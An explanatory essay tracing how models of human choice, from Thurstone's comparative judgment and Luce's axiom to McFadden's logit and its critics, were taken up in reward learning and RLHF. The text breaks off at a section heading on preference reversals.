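# How models of human choice moved from economics into reward learning research

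## What a model of choice is and where reward learning uses one

Reward learning is the part of AI research that infers what people want from what they do, choose or say. It produces a function that scores outcomes, and a machine then tries to maximise the score. To get from behaviour to scores, researchers have to assume something about how people choose, and they usually state this assumption as a formula that gives the probability of each possible choice. Psychologists, statisticians and economists wrote down the main formulas between the 1920s and the 1970s. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, list some of their older uses, such as predicting which car people will buy or which road they will take at a given price.

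Suppose a person reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on training language models, uses two poems about an optimistic goldfish that rival chatbots wrote in February 2025. One is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so the developer knows only that this reader preferred, say, the first. The developer stores the poems as a pair, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains a network to give the chosen poem a higher score, with the choice model's formula determining how much higher.

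Economists call such a score a utility, a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. AI researchers call it a reward, and the rule that assigns it a reward function. The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. After enough trials the thermostat should learn a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on when the room is too cold.

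The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write such a line for a good poem, so researchers try to learn the reward from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of what someone did in each state to infer the reward function that the person appears to maximise. Dynamic discrete choice, a closely related method in econometrics, estimates utilities from the sequences of choices that forward-looking people make. A reward model is a trained network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train a language model to score well on it.

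RLHF is now one of several stages in making a chatbot. Lambert's textbook lists it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. In May 2025, OpenAI described a similar process for ChatGPT, which it trains first on ideal responses and then through reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources.

### The logit choice rule

The formula behind most of this work is the logit choice rule, by which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Machine learning researchers also know it as softmax or, when they apply it to people, as Boltzmann rationality. Write r for an option's score and β for a number that sets how reliably the person goes for the higher score. Then

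P(A) = exp(β × r_A) / (the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options on offer).

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. With two options and β set to 1, the rule shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters. Economists often derive it from a random utility model, in which the person adds a random amount to each option's utility and chooses the option with the larger total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) introduces RLHF this way.

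If the first goldfish poem scores 3 and the second scores 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a reader prefers the first. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the gap stays the same.

The scores have no natural zero, so developers have to choose one. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2. Similarly, doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every score, so developers cannot tell from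 choices alone whether a reader is careless with strong preferences or careful with mild ones. Both are identification problems, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one reward function.

The same formula turns the reader's pick into training data. It uses the current scores to assign a probability to the pick, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the first poem leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the reader picks it and 1.31 when the reader picks the other. The push on the scores equals the probability the formula gave to the poem the reader didn't pick, so picking the first poem widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and picking the second narrows it with a push of 0.73. Over many thousands of picks, the network learns scores that make the readers' choices as probable as it can.

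Robotics researchers apply the logit rule to much more than choices between pairs. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) reviewed the kinds of human behaviour that robots had learned from and described each as a choice from a set of options, with probabilities given by the logit rule.

| What the person does | Options the person supposedly chose from | What the robot infers |
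|---|---|---|
| Compares two recorded motions | The two motions | The chosen motion probably scores higher |
| Demonstrates a task (IRL) | Every motion the person could have shown | The demonstrated motion scores near the top |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The corrected path beats the other possible corrections |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping there beats carrying on |
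| Gives an instruction in words | Everything the person could have said | Motions that fit the instruction score well on average |

The researcher shows the person the options only in the first row. For a demonstration or a push, the researcher has to guess which alternatives the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the reward. The off switch is the oddest case because, under this model, a person who hits it in a panic is comparing two futures for the robot and choosing between them with probabilities that follow an exponential curve.

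### What the formula assumes about people

Applying the formula to human choices first assumes that people have one scale on which every option has a fixed place, which rules out cycles. For example, readers might prefer A to B because it is funnier, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter, each time by 70 percent to 30. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then fits the closest approximation the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often. If the three pairs come up equally often, the closest approximation is three identical scores. The reward model would then predict an even split on every pair, though a clear majority of readers preferred one option in each.

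In RLHF, the single scale usually also has to represent a whole group of people. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If we assume for simplicity that every pair of answers was equally close, at least two explanations fit this figure. One is that all the labelers share a scale, the typical gap between answers is about 1.6, and each labeler goes against the scale at random about one time in six. Another is that labelers never make mistakes, but about one in six prefers the other answer on any given pair. The standard method treats the data as if the first explanation were true, so it counts disagreement as noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this makes the formula an assumption about whose preferences count, as well as about how people choose.

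The choice model assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring the lower-scored answer depends only on the gap in scores, not on the length of the answers or how tired the labeler is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values as other influences on real labels. Suppose labelers tend to miss errors in fluent prose. The formula has no separate term for that habit, so it affects the scores, and the reward model learns to reward fluent errors.

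Some researchers have modified the noise term. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. In the plain formula, mistakes vanish as the gap between two clips widens. Christiano and colleagues thought that real raters keep making them, so they assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, which caps every prediction at 95 percent. The change is sensible, but the extra mistakes are still unrelated to what is in the clips.

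Finally, the model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not change when others join or leave the set. With a gap of 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 however many other poems are on the screen. To collect data faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at once, then split each ranking into all its pairs, up to 36 per prompt. Treating those pairs as ordinary two-way comparisons implicitly assumes that a labeler would have compared two answers the same way without seeing the others. When the preference between two options does shift with what else is on offer or how someone presents them, psychologists call it a context effect. Many also argue that people often construct a preference while answering the question, in which case there was no fixed scale to measure.

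Most people who use the formula would not defend all of this as psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* denies that the model implies human values are "literally scalar or logistic", and Lambert's textbook calls it a useful approximation that often works well. Others see a substantive belief behind the practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique, describes it as the view that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. A related belief is the economists' doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that preferences should be inferred from choices, or that they are nothing more than patterns in choices.

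A result from Pukdee and colleagues supports the modest reading. Suppose that, for each prompt, a developer draws the chosen answers from one pile and the rejected answers from another, independently of each other. The resulting pairs satisfy the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and an answer's score is the logarithm of how much more common it is in the chosen pile than in the rejected one. Because this result doesn't assume that people assign utilities to answers, a good fit is weak evidence that they do. But the modest reading covers only predicting choices, and RLHF also trains a chatbot to raise the score. It then matters a good deal whether the score measures what people want or only separates the two piles.

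### Borrowing a formula, deriving it again, and taking up a debate

The same formula can reach a new field by different routes. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty justifications for the Bradley-Terry model, from axioms about choice to the playground game of conkers. The mathematician Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Two statisticians, one in 1986 and the other in 1988, justified it by a maximum-entropy argument (roughly, choosing the least committal set of probabilities that fits the known facts). The later one seems not to have known about the earlier one's work.

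Reward learning researchers have both borrowed the formula and derived it themselves. Christiano and colleagues borrowed it, naming Bradley and Terry and the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard as its sources, and compared it to chess ratings. Jeon and colleagues cited earlier uses in psychology and economics, but also derived the formula again with a maximum-entropy argument about a person who settles for options that are good enough on average.

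Researchers can take the formula from Luce or derive it from entropy. The mathematics is the same, but the route affects which criticisms they are likely to encounter. Luce's work leads to that of his critics, so it's fair to ask whether researchers who started there read the criticism. Researchers who started from entropy had no such connection to follow, and if they don't mention an old objection, they may simply not have known about it.

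Researchers can also know of an objection without acting on it, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of uptake. A debate is *cited* when a paper mentions it, *modelled* when researchers build it into a formal model or an experiment, and *in use* when it changes how developers ordinarily train systems. The objection to IIA is cited in textbooks. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) makes the assumption and its limitations a central theme of its first chapter. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) have modelled the objection in *RLHF and IIA*, showing that algorithms built on the assumption can favour responses that people do not prefer. The objection would be in use if developers routinely trained with a different formula, but Pukdee and colleagues still describe Bradley-Terry as the predominant approach in 2026.

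The last degree is the hardest for outsiders to establish because companies publish little about how they collect and use human judgments. According to Lambert's textbook, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Evidence about ordinary practice therefore comes mostly from papers, textbooks and occasional company statements. Claims that reward learning dropped a debate are also hard to establish, because they rest on the debate's absence from the papers someone has examined, and one overlooked paper could prove them wrong.

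## How psychologists and economists built the random utility model, 1927 to 1978

Most of the random utility model was already in a 1927 paper about comparing weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who lifts the same two weights many times will sometimes call the first one heavier and sometimes the second. Thurstone concluded that the sensation a weight produces fluctuates around a typical value, and that on each trial the person reports whichever weight feels heavier at that moment. The rate of contradiction then shows how far apart the two weights are on a mental scale:

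S_A - S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² - 2 × r × σ_A × σ_B).

Here S_A and S_B are the typical values, σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations within one judgment. The number x is the observed percentage converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the person picks A 84 percent of the time, x is 1. With equal spreads and no correlation, the typical values of A and B are 1.41 spreads apart. If r is 0.5, the same 84 percent implies a gap of 1 spread.

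Thurstone had reasons to expect a correlation, r, between a judge's impressions of two handwriting samples. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both, which makes r positive. But r can also be negative, because an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, which psychologists would now call a context effect. Thurstone could not estimate a separate r for each pair, because each new pair would add one observation and one unknown. He usually set r to zero, which he thought safe for complicated things like handwriting and children's drawings. In the simplest version of the law, he also assumed that all the spreads were equal.

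The law originally described one observer making many judgments. Thurstone extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, provided the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against ..." of what it is judging. Developers who pool the judgments of many labelers rely on much the same condition. Thurstone later applied the law to likes and dislikes instead of weights, which he called a rather severe test of the law in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*.

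### Chess players and experimental treatments

Ernst Zermelo reached a similar model from chess. He wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, so that counting wins would be unfair. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u and asserted that A beats B with probability u_A / (u_A + u_B). A player twice as strong as the opponent therefore wins two games in three. Zermelo then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood, and developers also use it to fit reward models.

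Zermelo applied the method to the 1924 New York chess tournament, which Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote to thank him. Few others noticed the paper. Glickman found no citation of it in the literature on paired comparisons before 1955, and later authors disagree on whether to date it 1928 or 1929. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the world federation adopted in the early 1970s, use the same basic model, but Elo did not cite Zermelo.

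The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula again in 1952, as a way to compare experimental treatments. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* recounts that they advised readers to compare the logarithms of the strengths, because logarithms put the treatments on a linear scale. Taking logarithms also turns Zermelo's fraction into the form that reward learning researchers use, where a reward model's score corresponds to the logarithm of a chess player's strength.

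### Luce's axiom

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom relates the choice probabilities in a small set of options to those in a larger one. Suppose readers choosing among three poems pick them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Under the axiom, if the third poem is removed, the other two divide its share in proportion to their own, giving 67 and 33 percent. The odds between them stay at 2 to 1 whether or not the third is available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

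An option's score is proportional to its share of choices in the full set. By the axiom, its share in any smaller set is its score divided by the sum of the scores in that set. Taking logarithms of the scores gives the logit choice rule, and restricting the set to two options gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Luce justified the axiom by imagining a person who first narrows the options to a subset and then chooses within it. For a simple decision, how the person narrows the options should not affect the final probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce expected the result of a complex choice to depend on the intermediate categories. He also doubted that maximum-entropy arguments applied to choice, yet some roboticists cite him and then derive his formula from entropy.

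The axiom appealed to experimenters because it saved work. If it holds, comparisons between pairs are enough to predict choices from any larger set. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of notes on preference modelling, lists this as an advantage of IIA for machine learning too, since researchers can break a ranking into pairs without losing information.

### From noise to the logit rule

By the end of the 1950s psychologists had two models of choice that looked unrelated. In Thurstone's, the value a person sensed in each option fluctuated, and the person always picked the option with the higher value at that moment. Luce's consisted only of a rule about choice probabilities. The economist Jacob Marschak, working partly with Henry Block, brought both into economics in 1960. He treated Thurstone's fluctuating sensation as a fluctuating utility, so that a consumer maximises a utility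 with a random part. Block and Marschak also proved that any set of choice probabilities that obeys Luce's rule can come from a random utility model, but their proof didn't give the distribution of the random part.

Eric Holman and Anthony Marley supplied the Gumbel distribution for the noise. It is a lopsided bell curve in which large positive values are much more common than large negative ones, and the chance of a value below x is exp(-exp(-x)). Options A and B have fixed utilities V_A and V_B, plus independent Gumbel noise e_A and e_B, and d is V_A - V_B. The derivation for two options takes four steps.

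1. The person chooses A when V_A + e_A is greater than V_B + e_B, that is, when e_B is less than e_A + d.
2. Suppose for the moment that e_A equals x. The chance that e_B falls below x + d is exp(-exp(-(x + d))), which is the same as exp(-exp(-d) × exp(-x)).
3. Since e_A could take any value, average this chance over all x, weighting each x by its Gumbel density, exp(-x) × exp(-exp(-x)). The double exponentials combine, and P(A) is the integral, over all x, of exp(-x) × exp(-(1 + exp(-d)) × exp(-x)).
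4. Substitute t = exp(-x). The integral becomes that of exp(-(1 + exp(-d)) × t) for t from zero to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + exp(-d)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. With more options, A has to beat every rival, so step 2 multiplies together one such chance for each rival, which is valid because the noise terms are independent. The 1 + exp(-d) in the last two steps becomes 1 plus the sum of exp(V_k - V_A) over all rivals k, so P(A) is exp(V_A) divided by the sum of exp(V_k) over all options. This is the logit choice rule. Halving the noise corresponds to doubling β.

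Daniel McFadden, the economist who did the most to apply the rule, proved the converse, that independent and identically distributed noise terms must be Gumbel for Luce's rule to hold on every set of options. The Gumbel distribution has several names in this literature. McFadden called it Weibull in 1976, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) uses "double-exponential".

In 1967 the statisticians Thompson and Singh proposed an explanation of how Gumbel noise could arise in the mind. They supposed that a sensation combines many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, the noise is normal, as Thurstone assumed, and if it is their maximum, the noise is usually Gumbel. Nobody seems to have chosen between the normal and Gumbel models for this reason. The two fit choices between pairs almost equally well, and Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for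 Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove results about reward modelling that cover both. The logit rule's practical advantage was that, with three or more options, it still had a formula that a 1960s computer could evaluate.

### What McFadden added

In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked McFadden for help with her thesis on how California's highway department chose freeway routes. McFadden knew the psychologists' work and proposed an econometric version of Luce's model. The utility of each route would be a weighted sum of its measured features, such as construction cost, length and the parkland it would take. The weights represented the department's tastes, and he would estimate them from its past decisions. He wrote a program to do this, but Cottingham finished her thesis before it worked. McFadden tells the story in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000).

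McFadden's account of the method, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated as a working paper in 1972 and came out in 1974. Once analysts know the weights, they can score an unbuilt route by taking a weighted sum of its features. A reward model scores new answers on the same principle, but uses a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

McFadden acknowledged that he had inherited much of this. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), he wrote that studying such decisions had led economists to "rediscover or translate" methods from psychology and statistics. The formula for several options was Luce's, and for two options it was the logistic model that biostatisticians already used. Describing options by their measurable features followed psychologists' practice of describing stimuli in physical terms. McFadden was also not the first economist to treat consumer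 choice as probabilistic. *Probabilising the consumer* traces earlier attempts by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, Marschak and Richard Quandt. In his Nobel lecture, McFadden said that, as statistics, the logit model was a small and, in retrospect, obvious contribution. He thought it drew more attention than its rivals because he had tied it directly to the theory of the consumer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave a similar reason for the prize, saying that earlier empirical studies of such choices had lacked a foundation in economic theory.

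The "economic" model of choice came mostly from psychology and statistics, and economists added an economic interpretation and much better applications. Machine learning courses can confuse this history. For example, Koyejo's slides credit Luce in 1959 with "Conditional logit analysis of qualitative choice behavior", which is McFadden's title.

### How the noise changed meaning

The economic interpretation changed what the random term stands for. For Thurstone, it was variation from moment to moment in how one observer perceived the same object, which *A Mental Unit of Measurement* distinguishes from ordinary error of observation. Economists before the 1960s had mostly analysed a single representative consumer and treated any departure from the predicted behaviour as error in the data. For McFadden, the random term stood for the part of people's reasons that the analyst could not observe.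 Two commuters with the same income and the same bus stop may choose differently, without either making a mistake, because one likes to read on the way to work.

McFadden pointed out in a 1976 survey that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is mathematically equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, from which the experimenter draws a new person each time. This equivalence made Thurstone's model attractive to economists, because everyone in the population version is perfectly rational.

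The random utility model does have a testable limit, which Block and Marschak worked out for sets of three and four options and McFadden later generalised with Marcel Richter. In the earlier cycle, 70 percent of readers preferred A to B, 70 percent preferred B to C, and 70 percent preferred C to A. Any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of those preferences, so if every reader were consistent, the three percentages could total no more than 200. They total 210, so some readers must be inconsistent. If each figure were 60 percent, consistent readers with different rankings could produce the cycle, but the logit rule still could not.

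An analyst who only wants to predict choices can leave open what the noise means. The designers of a machine that acts on the scores shouldn't, because disagreement like that among the InstructGPT labelers may reflect different tastes rather than mistakes. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* describes the usual practical approach as declaring the noise mistaken or irrational and optimising the rest. That approach is closer to Thurstone's reading of the noise than to McFadden's, even in papers that cite economists.

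### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Economists now usually teach it with buses. A traveller is equally likely to drive or take the bus, and all the buses are red. The bus company then paints half of them blue. The traveller doesn't care about the colour, so the two kinds of bus are equally popular. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so the car, the red bus and the blue bus each get a third. The rule therefore predicts that repainting the buses cuts the car's share from a half to a third, and that using ten colours would cut it to 9 percent.

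We would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to share the other half. The rule gets this wrong because it assumes independent noise terms. A traveller's hidden reasons for taking the red bus, such as hating to park, are equally reasons to take the blue one. With independent noise, the blue bus gets its own hidden reasons, so each new colour gives the bus another chance to be chosen. The same error can occur with near-identical robot motions or chatbot answers.

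McFadden's 1976 survey illustrates the problem with a pony and two bicycles, and draws from the psychologist Amos Tversky the broader lesson that the fault is shared by any formula based only on the average utility of each option, regardless of which options resemble each other. Switching from Gumbel to independent normal noise therefore doesn't help, because by symmetry the three equally good options would still get a third each.

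The failure can also occur when every individual obeys Luce's rule. Suppose that everyone does, but half of all travellers prefer the car to any bus by 99 to 1 and the other half prefer any bus to the car by 99 to 1. When the blue bus arrives, the car's share falls from 99 to 98 percent in the first group and from 1 to about 0.5 percent in the second. Overall the car keeps 49 percent of the travellers, close to the common-sense answer and far from a third. Anyone who pools many people's choices under one set of scores therefore has reason to worry about IIA, even if they think Luce was right about individuals.

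### Three repairs and what they cost

The repairs all allow the hidden reasons for similar options to go together. In nested logit, the analyst sorts the options into groups, here "car" and "bus". Every group gets an overall value, and people choose between groups and then within them. McFadden used a version for a study of shopping trips around 1970, and Moshe Ben-Akiva found a better formula for a group's value in 1972. For the buses it is

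λ × log(exp(V_red / λ) + exp(V_blue / λ)),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how distinct the options within the group are. At λ = 1 the formula gives ordinary logit again, and the car's share is a third. At λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between the hidden reasons for the two buses, the car gets 41 percent. As λ approaches 0 it gets back its half. The model remains easy to compute, but the analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together, and IIA still holds inside each group. Luce had foreseen that intermediate categories would matter in complex choices, and nested logit makes someone write them down.

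Correlated probit uses Thurstone's normal curve but allows the correlation that he had set to zero. At a correlation of 0.75, the car keeps a 42 percent share, almost the same as before. The analyst no longer needs to group the options, because correlations can come from the features they share. For example, if people differ in how much they like mechanical objects, the utilities of both bicycles rise or fall together.

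Probit is harder to compute than logit because its choice probabilities have no simple formula when there are three or more options. McFadden judged in 1976 that standard methods became impractical beyond four. Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a feasible way to estimate such a model in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*. They called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" but conceded that logit was extremely attractive for its simplicity. Probit also has more parameters to estimate. With ten options and no restrictions, choices can depend on as many as 44 separate variances and correlations.

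McFadden published a more general solution in 1978, the family of generalised extreme value models. The analyst picks a function G of the exponentiated utilities that satisfies certain mathematical conditions, then differentiates it to get the choice probabilities. If G is a plain sum, the result is ordinary logit, and grouping the terms gives nested logit. Other functions let an option belong to several groups, so that a tram could count partly as a bus and partly as a train. The formula is still quick to compute, but to choose G the analyst has to make assumptions about which options are alike.

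An analyst can reasonably be expected to do this for a handful of transport modes, but it is much harder when the options are all the paragraphs a chatbot might write.

### The San Francisco forecast

The random utility model had its most famous test when the San Francisco Bay Area built a new railway, BART, in the early 1970s. Planners then mostly used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden described this forecast in Access Magazine as loosely based on a gravity model "with a dollop of BART boosterism".

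McFadden's team surveyed individual commuters before the railway opened, fitted a logit model to their choices, and surveyed the same commuters again in 1975. McFadden's Nobel lecture reports the results for 631 people.

| Way to work | Model's prediction (standard error) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% (11.4) | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% (10.7) | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% (3.7) | 12.2% |
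| BART | 6.3% (2.5) | 6.2% |

The BART prediction was almost exactly right, which McFadden admitted was partly luck. With a standard error of 2.5 points, anything from about 1 to 11 percent would have been unsurprising. Even the top of that range is well below the official forecast of 15 percent, so the model clearly did better. But it had an advantage, because the reported predictions used the travel options each commuter actually had once BART was running, while the official forecasters had to work before it opened.

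The model was less precise about who would take the train than about how many people would. The lecture's figures imply that it gave the people who ended up riding BART an average probability of 29 percent of doing so, and everyone else about 5 percent. These probabilities are useful for predicting individual choices, but far from reliable. Much of the accuracy in the total came from individual errors that cancelled out.

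Some errors did not cancel. The model predicted too many bus riders and too few people driving alone, as expected from the red bus problem. When a train is added, a plain logit model reduces each commuter's probabilities of taking the car and the bus by the same proportion, but a real train probably competes more with the bus. The gaps are too small relative to the standard errors to prove this explanation. McFadden conceded that the team had treated substitution between modes poorly by later standards and had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. He concluded that the forecast had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons".

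The BART project still convinced planners in London, Paris and Hong Kong to adopt the method, and economists later extended it to sequences of choices. A quarter of a century after the project ended, McFadden wrote that, as far as he knew, BART's own managers were unaware that the forecasting tools had changed since 1970.

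## Objections raised in economics and psychology before reward learning began, 1938 to 1998

The red bus problem lies in the noise term, and McFadden and his contemporaries fixed it while still assuming that each option has a fixed utility for each person. Other critics challenged that assumption and had published their main objections by 1995, three years before the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning.

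### Revealed preference and expected utility

In the 1930s economists explained people's purchases by utility, which nobody could observe. Paul Samuelson proposed to do without it in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). He started from the goods a shopper buys at given prices, and mainly required the choices to be consistent. If the shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, the shopper must not buy B on another day when A costs no more. Samuelson later named this approach revealed preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to exclude longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. He proved that anyone who satisfies the stronger condition buys as if maximising some utility function, so economists could use utility again as a summary of behaviour.

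Such a summary puts the baskets in order but doesn't give the distances between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got the distances by considering gambles. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they proved a theorem that economists now usually state with four axioms:

1. The person can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is that they are equally good (completeness).
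2. A person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity).
3. If B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
4. A person who prefers A to B also prefers a 30 percent chance of A to a 30 percent chance of B, if the other 70 percent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero (independence).

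Anyone whose choices satisfy all four axioms acts as if they give each outcome a number, its utility, and pick the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, B has utility 0.7. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The independence axiom concerns what happens inside gambles and is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which concerns which options are available.

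The theorem matters to reward learning because, according to Lambert in *The Nature of Preferences*, it gives designers license to build reward functions. Reinforcement learning ordinarily maximises expected reward, which is the form von Neumann and Morgenstern described. But developers seldom ask people about gambles. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* suggests asking whether a user prefers reliably mediocre outputs or outputs that are great 90 percent of the time and bad the rest. It adds that no language model training experiment was known to have measured such preferences.

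### Allais and the value of certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged the independence axiom in 1953 with a pair of questions. The table presents them in the statistician Leonard Savage's later version, where each gamble is a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Prizes are in millions of francs.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
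| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C, because a 10 percent chance feels much like an 11 percent chance and the prize is five times larger. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same amount in A as in B, and the same amount in C as in D, so by the independence axiom they should not affect either choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so a person who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

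The pair is also a problem for anyone who wants to infer utilities from choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, then under expected utility, taking A implies that the utility of 500 million francs is less than 1.1 times that of 100 million, while taking D implies that it is more than 1.1 times. No utility function satisfies both conditions.

Savage, who had built his own theory of rational choice on a similar axiom, initially chose A and D himself. After writing out the tickets, he decided that D had been a mistake and switched to C. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable because certainty can have a value of its own. Whichever of them was right, the theorem fails to describe what many people do. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, accommodates Allais's pattern by assuming that people weight probabilities unevenly.

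### Choices that go in circles

Transitivity is harder to give up than independence, because without it no set of scores can rank the options in line with a person's preferences. Earlier experimenters had looked for systematic violations of transitivity and found nothing conclusive. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce them by designing options around a particular rule of thumb. An employer who cares most about intelligence, but doesn't trust small differences in test scores, might choose the more experienced applicant when the scores are close and the more intelligent one when they are far apart. The rule sounds sensible, but it can lead the employer to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

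Tversky offered Harvard students five gambles. The first, a, gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. With each later gamble the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so the last, e, gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. Tversky expected students to choose by prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and by chance of winning when comparing a with e. Of 18 students, 8 showed signs of this pattern in a first session, and Tversky tested those 8 on every pair 20 times over five weeks.

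Six of the eight students had cyclical preferences, and the pattern was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent. The Bradley-Terry model predicts from those four figures that the student would choose a over e 99.7 percent of the time, but the student did so 15 percent of the time.

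Tversky had selected the students and tuned the gambles, and he said the experiment didn't show how common such cycles are. It also isn't certain that any student's preferences were cyclical at a given moment. As with the three poems, consistent rankings that change from day to day could also produce a cycle. If so, the five percentages, counting 85 for e over a, could total no more than 400. They total 410, but with 20 trials per pair, that is too close to the limit to rule out this explanation. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reviews Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is still lacking. The logit rule fails whether the students' preferences were cyclical or were consistent rankings that changed from day to day.

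A theorem in Tversky's paper suggests that the problem isn't limited to gambles. Suppose people compare options one feature at a time, turn each difference into an advantage for one side, and add up the advantages. With three or more features, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is strictly proportional to the difference. If people ignore small differences in even one feature, some set of options will produce a cycle. Tversky expected people to compare this way more often when they see the options feature by feature, and to score each option as a whole when they see them one after the other. A labeler with two chatbot answers side by side may plausibly compare them on accuracy, then tone, then length.

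Most of the students insisted that their choices were transitive, and some found the evidence hard to believe. Tversky pointed out that people rarely notice a cycle in ordinary life. A car buyer might start with a $2,089 model and accept power steering, a radio and power brakes, because each adds little to the price of the car, until the total reaches $2,593. The buyer would realize that the extras weren't worth $504 only by comparing the final car with the original.

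### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

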